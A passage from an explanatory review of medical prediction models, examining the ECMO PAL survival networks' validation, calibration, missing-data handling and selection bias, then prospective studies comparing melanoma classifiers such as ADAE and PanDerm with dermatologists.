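| ECMO-ACCEPTS | 0.61 | 54.7% |

Predicting death for every patient would have been right about 54% of the time. ECMO-ACCEPTS was barely more accurate than that, while ECMO PAL was much more accurate. The 99% confidence interval for ECMO PAL's AUC is narrow (0.78 to 0.81), so its lead in these patients is unlikely to be due to chance.

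The comparison still put SAVE at some disadvantage. Stephens and colleagues applied it to the 4,476 patients they classed as having cardiogenic shock, excluding only 539 of the patients treated in 2021. But 1,120 of that year's patients had gone on ECMO during resuscitation, so at least 581 of the patients scored were of a kind SAVE was not designed for. Stephens and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a fairer comparison, and found the network better, but the main article doesn't report by how much. Some of ECMO PAL's lead over SAVE may come from using more blood tests and data from more recent patients.

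ECMO PAL usually ranked patients in the right order, but some of its predicted probabilities were probably well off. Stephens and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.22. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score about 0.25, while a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80 would typically score about 0.18.

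### The variables behind the VA forecasts

Lactate, age, bicarbonate, breathing rate and time on a ventilator before ECMO had the most influence on ECMO PAL's predictions. The effect of a cardiac arrest depended on lactate. Patients with low lactate did best with or without an arrest, probably because teams had connected some of them to ECMO very soon after the arrest. Patients who had an arrest and a lactate between 8 and 30 mmol/L did badly. SAVE deducts the same number of points for every arrest, so it can't make this distinction, although a developer could add this interaction to a regression by hand.

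The reason for ECMO and the patient's other illnesses added surprisingly little to the model's predictions. Stephens and colleagues suggest that the blood tests and other measurements already reflect them. Poor records could also explain this, because an illness that hospitals record unevenly can look unimportant even if it matters a great deal. Only 40% of patients had even one secondary diagnosis or other illness on record, while some centres listed more than 90 for a single patient.

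The only published criticism of either network appears to be a letter about a figure, *SHAP model explainability in ECMO–PAL mortality prediction*, by Valiente Fernández, Lesmes González de Aledo and colleagues (2023). The figure shows how much each variable raised or lowered each patient's forecast. Low lactate appeared on the side that they took to mean a higher risk of death, the opposite of what the ECMO PAL article said and of what doctors would expect. They suspected a graphical error. Stephens, Šeman and Hodgson (2023) replied in *SHAP Model Explainability in ECMO*.

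The axis probably shows survival, not death. The network's output is a chance of survival, and the equivalent plot for the VV network has survival on the right, with high lactate on the left. The confusion doesn't affect the accuracy figures. The article's account of breathing rate is harder to reconcile, because it links low rates to more deaths but then describes patients with the very lowest rates as having the lowest mortality.

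### The VV network after the pandemic

Stephens, Šeman and colleagues (2026) developed the second network, *ECMO PAL VV*, using data from 35,182 adults treated between 2017 and 2023, and kept 24 of 85 variables. They tested it on 4,318 patients from 2024. Its AUC was 0.78, well above the 0.63 for RESP in the same patients. The Lazzeri score, which they applied only to the 1,299 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, had an AUC of 0.59. But the network did much worse on the 2024 patients than in cross-validation.

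| | VA, 2017–2020 | VA, 2021 | VV, 2017–2023 | VV, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Deaths detected | 82.1% | 77.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% |
| Survivors identified | 66.2% | 66.7% | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 72.7% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome | 58.7% | 54.4% | 59.4% | 64–67% |

The last figure in the table follows from the others. If *s* is the share of 2024 patients who survived, the network's accuracy is 0.81*s* + 0.57(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 0.73 gives *s* = 0.67. The same calculation from the share of its predictions that were correct gives 0.64, and rounding can explain the difference.

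A rule that always predicted survival would therefore have been right for 64% to 67% of the 2024 patients, only 6 to 9 points below the VV network's accuracy. RESP, at 65%, did no better than this rule. In cross-validation, the VV network had beaten the rule by 19 points. The VA network's lead hardly changed between its two tests (17 and 18 points), so its small loss of accuracy is less worrying than it looks.

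Among 1,000 patients like those of 2024, 650 would survive and 350 would die. The network would correctly predict about 200 of the deaths, but it would also predict death for about 124 of the survivors. If a team stopped ECMO whenever the network predicted death, more than a third of the patients taken off it would otherwise have survived.

Accuracy understates the network's performance. When about two-thirds of patients survive, even a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.78 can be right only about 74% of the time, so the network could do only slightly better than the simple rule of always predicting survival. That rule, however, has an AUC of only 0.5. The network's output contains information about risk, but not enough to make a yes-or-no forecast very useful.

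Stephens and colleagues attribute part of the decline to COVID-19. It was the reason for ECMO in 10,072 (29%) of the training patients, but only 2.2% of the 2024 patients had it. In the training data, half of the COVID-19 patients survived, compared with 63% of the others. At those rates, about 63% of the 2024 patients would have survived, close to the 64% to 67% who did. The drop in the share of patients with COVID-19 is therefore enough to explain most of the rise in survival.

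The lower death rate explains only part of the network's errors. A lower death rate makes predictions of death less likely to be correct, but on its own it would have reduced the share that were correct from 77% to about 71%, not to the actual 63%. It also would not have changed the share of deaths the network detected, which fell by 14 points. The network had become worse at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would live.

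Losing the COVID-19 patients could also have contributed to the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.78, if their deaths were easier to predict. But knowing only whether a patient had COVID-19 would give an AUC of about 0.56 in the training data, so losing these patients is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Some of the rest may be because the cross-validation result was too high, since Stephens and colleagues used the same patients to choose the variables and tune the network.

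The researchers removed COVID-19 as a variable from the final network because so few current patients have it. A version that kept the variable detected only 52% of deaths in 2024, compared with 57% without it. One possible reason is that a network that can attribute the pandemic's extra deaths to COVID-19 gives everyone else a lower risk, so fewer of the 2024 patients cross the 50% line and count as predicted deaths. If so, lowering the threshold would have detected some of the missed deaths. The lower detection rate doesn't show that the version with COVID-19 was worse at ranking patients by risk.

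### A later year of the same registry

In 2023 Stephens and colleagues called their test on the 2021 patients an external validation. Under the definitions used here it was a temporal validation, because the patients came from the same registry and must mostly have come from the same hospitals. The 2026 article uses the term temporal validation and acknowledges that "true external validation was not possible", because the authors' institutions all contribute to the registry.

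The difference matters for the claim that ECMO PAL works worldwide. Testing a network on the next year's patients from the same 467 hospitals doesn't show how it would do elsewhere, even though it has learned from more varied practice than a network trained in a single hospital. The VV registry data also come mostly from North America (68.2%), with 17.2% from Europe and 6.2% from the Asia-Pacific region. Stephens and colleagues expect the VV network to be less accurate in regions that supplied little data, and advise caution there.

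Researchers could have run a stricter test within the registry by training the network on some hospitals or continents and testing it on the rest, as Moor and colleagues did with their sepsis databases. The VV training data came from 633 centres and the whole dataset from 660, which suggests that about 27 centres contributed only in 2024. Their patients could have formed a small external test set, though the data would still have relied on ELSO's definitions and forms.

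### Missing values filled in with the outcome

Lactate was the most important variable in the VV network, but 48.8% of the lactate values were missing. Stephens and colleagues filled the gaps with a method called chained equations. It fits a model that predicts each variable from the others, fills each gap with the predicted value plus some random variation, and repeats this for all the variables until the results settle. In this study, the predictors included whether the patient survived, for both the training patients and the 2024 test patients.

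Statisticians often recommend using the outcome to fill in missing lactate values when they want to estimate how strongly lactate is related to death, because leaving the outcome out makes the relation look weaker than it is. This is a problem when testing predictions, because the network is supposed to predict the outcome from lactate values that the outcome helped to determine.

Suppose that 60% of patients who die and 40% of those who survive have high lactate. If equal numbers live and die, a rule that predicts death whenever lactate is high will be right for 60% of patients. Suppose also that nobody measured lactate in another 200 patients, 100 of whom die. The rule can't be used for them at the bedside, and a guess would be right half the time. If a researcher uses the outcomes to fill in the missing values, about 60 of the patients who died and 40 of those who survived will get a high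 value. The rule will then be right for about 60% of these patients too, but only because the filled-in values were based on the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

The 60% figure is a fair estimate of how the rule would perform if every patient had a lactate test, provided the missing values would have followed the same pattern as the measured ones. It is too high for a hospital where half the patients have no lactate test.

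The pattern of missing data may also have differed. Stephens and colleagues wrote that values in the VA data were not missing at random, partly because teams often lack blood results for patients connected to ECMO during resuscitation. Some key VA variables, including lactate, were missing up to 44% of their values. They used a different method to fill those gaps, and the main article doesn't say whether that method included the outcome.

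In the VV article, Stephens and colleagues defend the filled-in values by arguing that more than 15,000 training patients and 2,000 test patients had a measured lactate, enough to reproduce its distribution accurately. A large sample makes the method more precise, but it doesn't answer the objection, because values filled in from a precise estimate of how lactate differs between survivors and non-survivors contain just as much information about the outcome.

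This makes lactate's top ranking a little suspicious. Among patients with a measured value, the median was 1.7 mmol/L in survivors and 2.0 in those who died, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. A rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles gives an AUC of about 0.57 for lactate alone and 0.63 for age alone, yet lactate ranked above age in the network. Lactate may legitimately rank higher because it is more informative in combination with pH and bicarbonate, or the filled-in values may have separated the two groups more cleanly than real ones do. Repeating the ranking on patients with a measured lactate would help distinguish these explanations.

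Stephens and colleagues tested what happens when a user lacks some of the data. They replaced up to ten randomly chosen variables per patient with the median from the training data, as an app might do with an empty field. Accuracy fell from 71% to 60% as the number of replaced variables rose to ten, ending below the accuracy of predicting that every patient survives.

Ten missing values out of 24 is a lot, and a better way of filling gaps without the outcome might reduce the network's performance less than a fixed median does. But the variables that weren't replaced still included values filled in using the outcome, so even this test may overstate the network's performance. A cleaner test, which would need no new patients, would start from the original 2024 records, fill every gap without using the outcome, and score the network again.

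According to Monash University's *ECMO PAL*, a page about the VA version, users of the free web app will get a more accurate prediction if they enter more data. That is reasonable advice, but a user who can fill in only half the fields also needs to know how much less accurate the prediction is.

### Patients who never enter the registry

The registry includes only people who went on ECMO, so it has no record of patients whom doctors considered for ECMO but turned down. The resulting selection bias affects forecasts, and neither filling gaps in existing records nor adding more registry data will correct it.

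Suppose a group of 75-year-old patients have identical entries for lactate, ventilator time and everything else the network uses. Half are otherwise fit and half are frail, but the network has no variable for frailty. On ECMO, 60% of the fit patients would survive and 20% of the frail ones. If doctors put only the fit patients on ECMO, the registry will show 60% survival, and the network will learn to forecast 60% for anyone with those entries. For a frail patient, that forecast is three times the true chance of survival. Testing the network on registry patients would not reveal the error, because the frail patients are missing from the test data as well.

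The VV network may reflect this. Stephens and colleagues found high survival among patients with a lactate of about 3 to 10 mmol/L and a blood pH between 7.0 and 7.2, who would normally be considered very ill. They suggest that earlier choices about whom to treat may explain such patterns. Doctors may accept a patient with results this bad mainly when the cause is likely to pass quickly, as in a severe asthma attack. In the training data, 91% of patients with asthma survived.

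Doctors' choices also vary for reasons that have little to do with the patient. Soled and colleagues interviewed clinicians whose age limits ranged from 60 to 80. During a surge in demand, one hospital lowered its limit to below 50. One clinician worked at a hospital with funding for about 20 ECMO patients a year, and another admitted accepting some patients because the unit had been quiet. Several said that one forceful colleague had swayed the whole team, or that a recent success had made them more willing to try again with a similar patient.

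In 2023 Stephens and colleagues suggested that this variation may partly help, because an international registry includes hospitals with looser criteria as well as strict ones. This widens the range of patients the network is trained on. But the network still cannot distinguish a frail patient whom only some hospitals would accept from a fit one, and patients whom no hospital accepts are still missing from the registry.

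Even a perfect forecast of survival on ECMO wouldn't predict survival without it. Randomised trials do include untreated patients. Birlik, Hamlaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO) Prediction of Mortality and Integrated Complication*, describe an analysis by Kresoja and colleagues of one such trial, ECLS-SHOCK, which tested early VA ECMO. In a model predicting death soon afterwards, whether the patient had received early ECMO accounted for only 1.1% of total variable importance. This suggests that a model can predict deaths quite well while containing almost no information about the effect of ECMO, though it doesn't identify which patients the treatment helped or harmed.

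Some of Soled's interviewees proposed a more modest remedy, that hospitals track the patients they refuse as well as those they accept. These records would show how many refused patients survive anyway. They would supply some of the data missing from the registry, but not a clean estimate of ECMO's benefit, because doctors don't refuse patients at random.

Stephens and colleagues accept most of this. They consider the VA network of limited use for deciding whether to start ECMO, and the VV network unsuitable for guiding an individual patient's care unless a prospective study supports that use. Monash University's press release about the VA network, *AI with a heart*, describes the aim as better decisions about "patient selection, management and resource allocation", but does not mention the patients missing from the data.

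### Comparing hospitals

Stephens and colleagues instead recommend the networks for comparing hospitals, because a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent. The usual method is to add up the predicted chances of survival for all of a hospital's patients and compare the total with the number who survived. Suppose the network predicts 40 survivors among one hospital's 100 patients and 46 survive, while it predicts 70 among another hospital's 100 patients and 65 survive. The first hospital did better than predicted, although the second has the higher survival rate.

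This use is less demanding because errors about individual patients partly cancel out across a group. If the network gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, it can't identify which ones will survive, but its forecast of about 40 survivors can still be accurate.

Calibration errors don't cancel out, though, and the VV evidence on calibration is limited. Stephens and colleagues checked calibration on the training data, not on the 2024 patients. Even in the training data, survival was somewhat higher than predicted among patients with poor forecasts and lower than predicted among those with very good ones. A hospital that treats mostly very sick patients would therefore look slightly better than it is, and one with easier cases would look slightly worse.

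Calibration also changes with time. For the VA network, Stephens and colleagues plan a major update every two or three years, with small yearly adjustments in between to account for mortality falling by 0.2% to 0.5% a year. Adjustments of that size would not have kept up with the change in VV survival when COVID-19 receded. If expected survival is too low by the same amount for every hospital, the hospitals' ranking stays the same, but those that had treated many COVID-19 patients would be affected differently from the rest.

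Missing data could do more damage in a comparison of hospitals than in a forecast for one patient. If ELSO used the outcome to fill in missing values, as the VV study did, patients who died would tend to be assigned worse blood results than similar patients who lived. The network would then predict more deaths at a hospital where more patients had died, and a poorly performing hospital with incomplete records would look closer to average. The VV article doesn't describe how ELSO's reports will handle missing data, but they would need a method that doesn't use the outcome.

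Selection also distorts comparisons between hospitals. In the example of the 75-year-olds, the network learned to predict 60% survival. A hospital that accepted the frail patients as well as the fit ones would have 40% survival and appear to be failing, although its care was just as good. If hospitals are judged on such figures, they will have a reason to refuse frail patients. Recording frailty would reduce the problem, but only if hospitals graded it the same way.

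Stephens and colleagues propose using the VV network's better performance on survivors to identify patients who died but should have survived, and so find where a hospital is falling short. This may be a sensible way to choose cases for review. But across all the hospitals combined, about 23% of the 2024 patients predicted to survive died. Most of these deaths probably reflect the limits of the forecast, or complications no one could have foreseen, so a reviewer would have to read the notes before blaming anyone.

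The networks are going into use for this purpose anyway. ELSO (2018) already offered its members risk-adjusted comparisons with other hospitals on its reporting platform. As of April 2026, Stephens and colleagues were adding both ECMO PAL networks to ELSO's reports, which would let more than 660 hospitals compare their results with those of a region, a country or centres of similar size. They call it the first worldwide use of an AI application for ECMO. There is a good case for replacing SAVE and RESP in these reports, since both networks ranked patients much better than those scores did in the same registry. A published calibration check on current patients in each region would strengthen that case.

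### Independent tests

No group outside the developers appears to have published a test of either network. Birlik and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2025, found 25 machine-learning studies of ECMO and judged that most such models still lacked external validation. In their introduction, they mention an analysis of 23,812 VA patients in the ELSO registry with an AUC of 0.80, against 0.61 for SAVE. This is almost certainly ECMO PAL itself, whose training and test patients total 23,182, rather than independent confirmation.

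*Scoping review of contemporary adult venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (VA ECMO)*, from June 2026, discusses only externally validated scores with acceptable accuracy. It names SAVE, modified SAVE and two versions of PREDICT VA-ECMO, but not ECMO PAL.

Lee and colleagues built a smaller VV model from the records of 368 patients at 16 Korean centres and, unlike ECMO PAL VV, it has been externally validated. Stephens and colleagues report that its AUC for death within 90 days was 0.75 in that validation. ECMO PAL VV's AUC was similar, at 0.78 in 2024, although the outcomes and patients differ. A very large registry may therefore have improved accuracy less than its size suggests, at least with measurements from a single moment before treatment.

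Stephens and colleagues think that using data from a single moment puts an upper limit on their network's accuracy, because the data don't show how the patient responds to ECMO. They suggest adding later measurements. Birlik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which data collected during ECMO improved survival forecasts. Like Ayers's network, a model that needs these later data couldn't inform the decision to start ECMO.

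It also appears that no study has compared either network with clinicians' survival forecasts for the same patients. Staff in the Düsseldorf pilot were right about as often for VA ECMO patients as ECMO PAL was, but they judged different patients and had more time to observe them. The closest direct comparison concerns brain injury in children on ECMO. According to Birlik and colleagues, a 2020 neural network by Shah and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.76 and did better than clinicians, who detected 39% of the injuries and correctly ruled out injury in 69% of the children without one. For adult survival, researchers could ask staff to estimate each patient's percentage chance of survival when ECMO starts, and run ECMO PAL on the data the team has at that moment, even if incomplete.

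## From 2023: melanoma classifiers tested on arriving patients

Researchers have compared melanoma networks with clinicians looking after the same patients, which has not yet been done for ECMO PAL. Three studies published in 2023 and 2024 tested networks on photographs of lesions that doctors were examining in the clinic. These doctors saw the patients in person, unlike the dermatologists in the earlier reader studies. In most of the comparisons, however, a doctor had already found the lesion suspicious enough to remove, and this selection affected the results of both doctors and networks.

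### A phone system in Australia and Austria

*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) tested two networks on images from a phone with a simple optical attachment, at two referral centres in different countries. One network was new and sorted pigmented lesions into seven categories. The other came from ISIC and had done better than clinicians in experiments. The study compared both networks with specialists and dermatology trainees, and judged diagnosis and management separately.

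The diagnosis part covered 172 suspicious lesions that doctors were about to remove or biopsy, of which 84 were malignant. The new network assigned lesions to the right category about as often as the specialists did (1.2 percentage points more, with an interval from 6.9 fewer to 9.2 more) and much more often than the trainees did (21.5 points more). The ISIC network was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists, despite its earlier success.

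Results for melanoma alone appear in Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues' *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a 2026 meta-analysis.

| | Melanomas identified (of 55) | Other lesions called melanoma (of 117) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 34 | 17 |
| Trainees | 23 | 32 |
| New network | 28 | 7 |
| ISIC network | 9 | 2 |

The new network matched the specialists overall but identified only half of the melanomas, probably in part because it chose the most probable category for each lesion. If it gave a lesion a 45% probability of being a mole and a 40% probability of being a melanoma, it would classify the lesion as a mole, although most doctors would remove a lesion with a 40% chance of being melanoma. The specialists' 21 misses were less serious than they look because the patients were having those lesions removed or biopsied anyway.

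The management part was closer to a routine skin check. It covered 5,696 lesions on 66 high-risk patients, about 86 each, and only 18 of the lesions were malignant. The options for each lesion were to dismiss it, monitor it for three months or biopsy it. To judge lesions that had no pathologist's report, Menzies and colleagues relied first on whole-body photographs taken one to four years earlier, because a mole that hasn't changed since then is unlikely to be a melanoma.

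Specialists made the right decision slightly more often than the best version of the network, by 0.5 percentage points if monitoring counts as dismissal and 0.4 if it counts as a biopsy. Half a percentage point is about 28 lesions, more than the number of malignant lesions. Dismissing every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless here for judging how many cancers were missed.

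Compared with the trainees, the network was 0.4 points worse under the first way of counting and 0.4 points better under the second. The 18 malignant lesions could shift the result by at most 0.3 points, so most of this reversal must come from harmless lesions that the trainees chose to monitor. So the ranking depends on how much an unnecessary return visit matters. Menzies and colleagues judged the system accurate for diagnosing suspicious lesions in specialist clinics but advised more caution in using it for management.

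### An open algorithm with a fixed threshold

ADAE ("All Data Are Ext") is a melanoma classifier that anyone can download. It won ISIC's 2020 contest, which 3,308 teams entered. It averages the outputs of 90 networks, made by training each of 18 models five times on different portions of public dermoscopic images.

Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE at the New York and New Jersey clinics of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in the PROVE-AI study, reported in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*. They enrolled 435 patients who had agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. The patients had 603 lesions, of which 95 were melanomas. Before enrolling the first patient, the researchers set the threshold to the score that had caught 95% of the melanomas in the contest's test images.

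In the clinic, ADAE correctly identified 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8% (91.1% to 98.9%), and correctly classified 190 of the 508 other lesions as not melanoma, a specificity of 37.4%. Thresholds set on one collection of images often fail on another, so the close match in sensitivity is a success. However, the test was not fully external, because the cancer centre had supplied some of the contest images used to set the threshold.

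ADAE's AUC in the clinic was 0.857, well below the 0.949 it had reached on the full contest test set. But its AUC was 0.854 on the contest images that had a pathologist's diagnosis, so the move from stored images to the clinic doesn't explain the drop. The easy cases in the contest were mostly lesions that nobody had biopsied.

Specificity also depended heavily on which dermatologist had chosen the lesions. Five dermatologists supplied 97% of them.

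| Dermatologist | Lesions | Melanomas | Lesions biopsied per melanoma | ADAE's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 23 | 16.9 | 45% |
| 2 | 91 | 26 | 3.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 56 | 29 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | – | 21% |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 2.0 | 9% |

A dermatologist who biopsies readily will include many fairly ordinary moles, so a network can clear more lesions than it could for a dermatologist who biopsies only the most worrying ones. Dermatologist 4 doesn't fit this pattern. The dermatologists' patients also differed, which matters because ADAE cleared fewer lesions in older people and on sun-damaged skin. Without dermatologist 1, the study's specificity would have been about 18% instead of 37%.

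The choice of lesions also made the comparison unfair to the dermatologists. Before seeing ADAE's score, each dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma, and these estimates had an AUC of 0.780, significantly lower than ADAE's. But the dermatologists had already picked the lesions. They had not removed any mole they could confidently recognise as harmless, so those correct judgements did not count towards their AUC.

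The dermatologists' AUC rose to 0.816 after they saw the score, and they said they would skip the biopsy for 171 lesions that were not melanoma and 4 that were. If missing one melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, the net saving is 171 − 4 × 19 = 95 biopsies, or about 16 per 100 lesions. Following ADAE's threshold mechanically would have spared 190 biopsies and missed 3 melanomas, a net saving of about 22 per 100. The gap would close if ADAE had missed two more melanomas or the dermatologists two fewer, so it isn't good evidence that the dermatologists should have deferred to the algorithm.

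All four missed melanomas were invasive, and ADAE had flagged three of them, so in those cases the dermatologists would have overruled a correct warning. The misses harmed no one, because every lesion was biopsied whatever the dermatologist answered. The study had no group of dermatologists who reconsidered their decisions without a score, so some of the 175 changes may have come from reconsidering alone.

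*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, warns that false positives would create a substantial workload if doctors biopsied every lesion that ADAE flagged. That would be true for lesions they would otherwise leave alone. In the role that Marchetti and colleagues tested, the dermatologist has already decided on a biopsy, so the algorithm can only prevent biopsies.

### ADAE in eight German hospitals

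Brinker's group then tested ADAE on a much larger collection in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024). They collected images of 1,910 lesions from eight university hospitals between April 2021 and March 2023. Doctors suspected melanoma in every lesion and removed it. The hospitals used four camera set-ups, and a doctor took six pictures of each lesion from varying angles, avoiding ink marks. ADAE scored each picture and averaged the results.

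Heinlein and colleagues used the lesions from hospital 8 to set a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85%, lower than the 95% in PROVE-AI. They then compared ADAE with the diagnoses the treating doctors recorded at the other seven hospitals. Some of these doctors had not yet completed specialist training.

The study's counts also show what would happen under two simple rules for combining the doctor's and ADAE's answers.

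| Call it melanoma if | Melanomas identified (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor does | 479 (73%) | 760 (83%) |
| ADAE does | 602 (92%) | 618 (67%) |
| Either does | 623 (95%) | 545 (59%) |
| Both do | 458 (70%) | 833 (91%) |

ADAE identified 123 more melanomas than the doctors and raised 142 more false alarms, or about one extra false alarm for each extra melanoma. Almost any doctor would accept that trade. ADAE led by only 79.8% to 78.1% on balanced accuracy, the study's main measure. This measure understates ADAE's advantage because it averages sensitivity and specificity, which in this collection gives one melanoma only as much weight as 1.4 false alarms.

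But a doctor who recorded "not melanoma" still removed the lesion, so the clinics did not miss those 123 melanomas. At this threshold, ADAE would have spared 618 patients an operation and left 51 melanomas in place, or about 12 operations avoided per melanoma missed. A doctor willing to do 9 needless operations to find one melanoma would benefit from using it this way, while one willing to do 19 would do better to keep removing all of these lesions. In PROVE-AI, which used a more cautious threshold, ADAE spared about 63 biopsies per melanoma missed. The two results don't lie on a single curve, because the patients, cameras and number of pictures also differed, but they show how much the threshold can change what the same algorithm is useful for.

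Heinlein and colleagues argue that doctors and ADAE could do better together, noting that at least one of them was right about 95% of the melanomas and 91% of the other lesions. The last two rows of the table show that no simple rule achieves both figures at once. To reach both, a doctor would have to know which answer to believe every time the two disagreed.

The doctors' confidence may help indicate whether they or ADAE are more likely to be right. When the doctors were least sure, their balanced accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, and ADAE's was 75%. When they were most sure, theirs was 90% and ADAE's was 82%. The doctors also did better on palms and soles, while ADAE did better on the head and neck.

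ADAE did badly at hospital 3, where its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.921 at the other hospitals combined. Judging by its figures, it cleared only about a third of the harmless lesions there. Heinlein and colleagues mention that hospital 3's patients were older and had lighter skin, but their median age was only 2.5 years higher, which can't explain much of the gap. When they excluded hospital 3, they found no significant differences between the remaining hospitals. Still, a new clinic can't know in advance whether ADAE will perform as poorly there as it did at hospital 3.

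The study's *P* values also need caution. It reports *P* < 0.001 for almost every comparison between doctors and ADAE, even for sensitivities of 92.3% and 89.7% at hospital 3, a difference of one melanoma out of 39. Heinlein and colleagues probably ran the test on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, which makes even trivial differences look significant. The overall gap in sensitivity is far too large for this to matter, but the small lead in balanced accuracy could be due to chance.

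### Eleven studies combined

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, also from Brinker's group, published their meta-analysis in March 2026. It covers 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients.

| | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 9 | 78.6% (67.5–88.1%) | 75.2% (63.3–84.3%) |
| AI | 5 | 80.9% (63.6–94.5%) | 75.6% (64.5–85.6%) |
| Dermatologists with AI | 1 | 91.9% | 83.7% |

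The results in the first two rows are similar, but the intervals are wide enough that either side could be much better than the other. Finding no significant difference in data like these is weak evidence that the two are equal.

A single result can easily shift the averages because each counts equally, whatever its size. The five AI studies supplied ten results, four of which came from two versions of one commercial product. The ISIC network that identified 9 of 55 melanomas in Menzies's study has the same weight as a result based on 140 melanomas. Without that network, the average sensitivity for AI would be 88%, and without Menzies's trainees, the average for dermatologists would be 83%.

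The two averages also come largely from different patients. Three of the dermatologist studies date from 2002 to 2009, long before the networks existed. The meta-analysis includes the doctors' sensitivity from the German study (73.4%) but not ADAE's (92.2%), because Heinlein and colleagues collected the images prospectively but analysed them with ADAE afterwards. Leaving out ADAE's result follows the inclusion rules, but it removes the largest direct comparison from the meta-analysis.

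Three of the included studies compared dermatologists and AI directly.

| Study | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, AI | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan, 2021 (two networks) | 88.1% and 83.1% | 96.6% | 78.8% and 75.3% | 29.3% |
| Menzies, 2023 (new network, specialists) | 50.9% | 61.8% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| Winkler, 2023 | 81.6% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 72.1% |

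In all three, the networks missed more melanomas than the dermatologists and raised fewer false alarms, the reverse of ADAE's result in Germany. The thresholds probably explain much of this. Heinlein and colleagues had set ADAE's threshold to favour sensitivity, whereas the networks in the MacLellan and Winkler studies classified a lesion as suspicious at a score of 0.5 or more. The MacLellan study also makes its dermatologists look less accurate than they were, because it counted a decision to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma, and doctors often remove lesions they think are probably harmless.

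### One study of assisted dermatologists

The figure for assisted dermatologists comes entirely from a 2023 study by Winkler's group, with 22 dermatologists and 228 lesions, 38 of them melanomas. The published sensitivity of 91.9% appears to be a mistake, since no whole number out of 38 gives that percentage. The meta-analysis's chart shows that the assisted dermatologists found all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%, and gives 91.9% as their balanced accuracy.

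The corrected result is better than the published one, but with only 38 melanomas the true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%. On their own, the dermatologists missed 6 melanomas and the network missed 7. With the network's help, the dermatologists corrected all 6 of their misses and were not misled by any of the network's 7. Doctors in the image experiments fell well short of this perfect result, as did the dermatologists in PROVE-AI, who would have left 3 melanomas that ADAE had flagged. A second sample of 38 melanomas would probably give a worse result.

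Specificity rose from 72.1% to 83.7%, which meant 22 fewer false alarms among 190 lesions. The network alone reached 88.9% but missed seven melanomas.

### Why most of the studies had a high risk of bias

All 11 studies enrolled consecutive patients, but nine included only lesions that were pigmented, came from pigment cells or were already suspected to be melanoma. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues judged that this restriction probably makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

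Nine studies also classified lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma. A network that labels a basal cell carcinoma "not melanoma" is scored as correct, even if it failed to distinguish the lesion from a harmless mole. In PROVE-AI, by contrast, ADAE flagged all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, and these were counted as false alarms although the patients needed treatment.

Some studies had smaller flaws. One scored whole patients instead of lesions, so missing a melanoma didn't count as an error if another was found on the same patient. In nine studies, it was unclear whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis, which could have influenced them in doubtful cases.

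### Naming a lesion and recognising a cancer

A few months after the meta-analysis found AI and dermatologists roughly equal, Anriot and colleagues reported that experts were still more accurate. In their study, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience named the right diagnosis in 74.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm's image-only version and 56.7% for an older convolutional network. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, adds that there were nine categories to choose from and that the 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and difficult lesions, with pictures of varying quality.

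This was a reader study, despite the "real-world" in that headline. The 652 physicians judged stored photographs and case notes on a test platform. The results therefore show how physicians compare with networks on realistic cases, but not how they perform with a patient in the room.

Most of the apparent conflict with the meta-analysis comes from the different mix of doctors, since a network can match the average dermatologist and still do worse than the best. The meta-analysis put all dermatologists, including trainees, into one group. Anriot and colleagues separated them by experience and found that PanDerm did better than those with under three years, about as well as those with three to ten, and worse than the experts.

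The networks also differed. Those in the meta-analysis were all convolutional networks, some much stronger than others, as Menzies's two systems show. PanDerm is a foundation model that can handle close-up photographs, dermoscopic images, pathology slides and whole-body photographs, according to the University of Queensland's *Giving doctors an AI-powered head start on skin cancer* (2025). Here, the version that also used close-up photographs and patient details did worse than the image-only one.

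When lesions were classified only as benign or malignant, PanDerm's image-only version had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 against the physicians' 0.65, and its specificity was 94% against their 65%.

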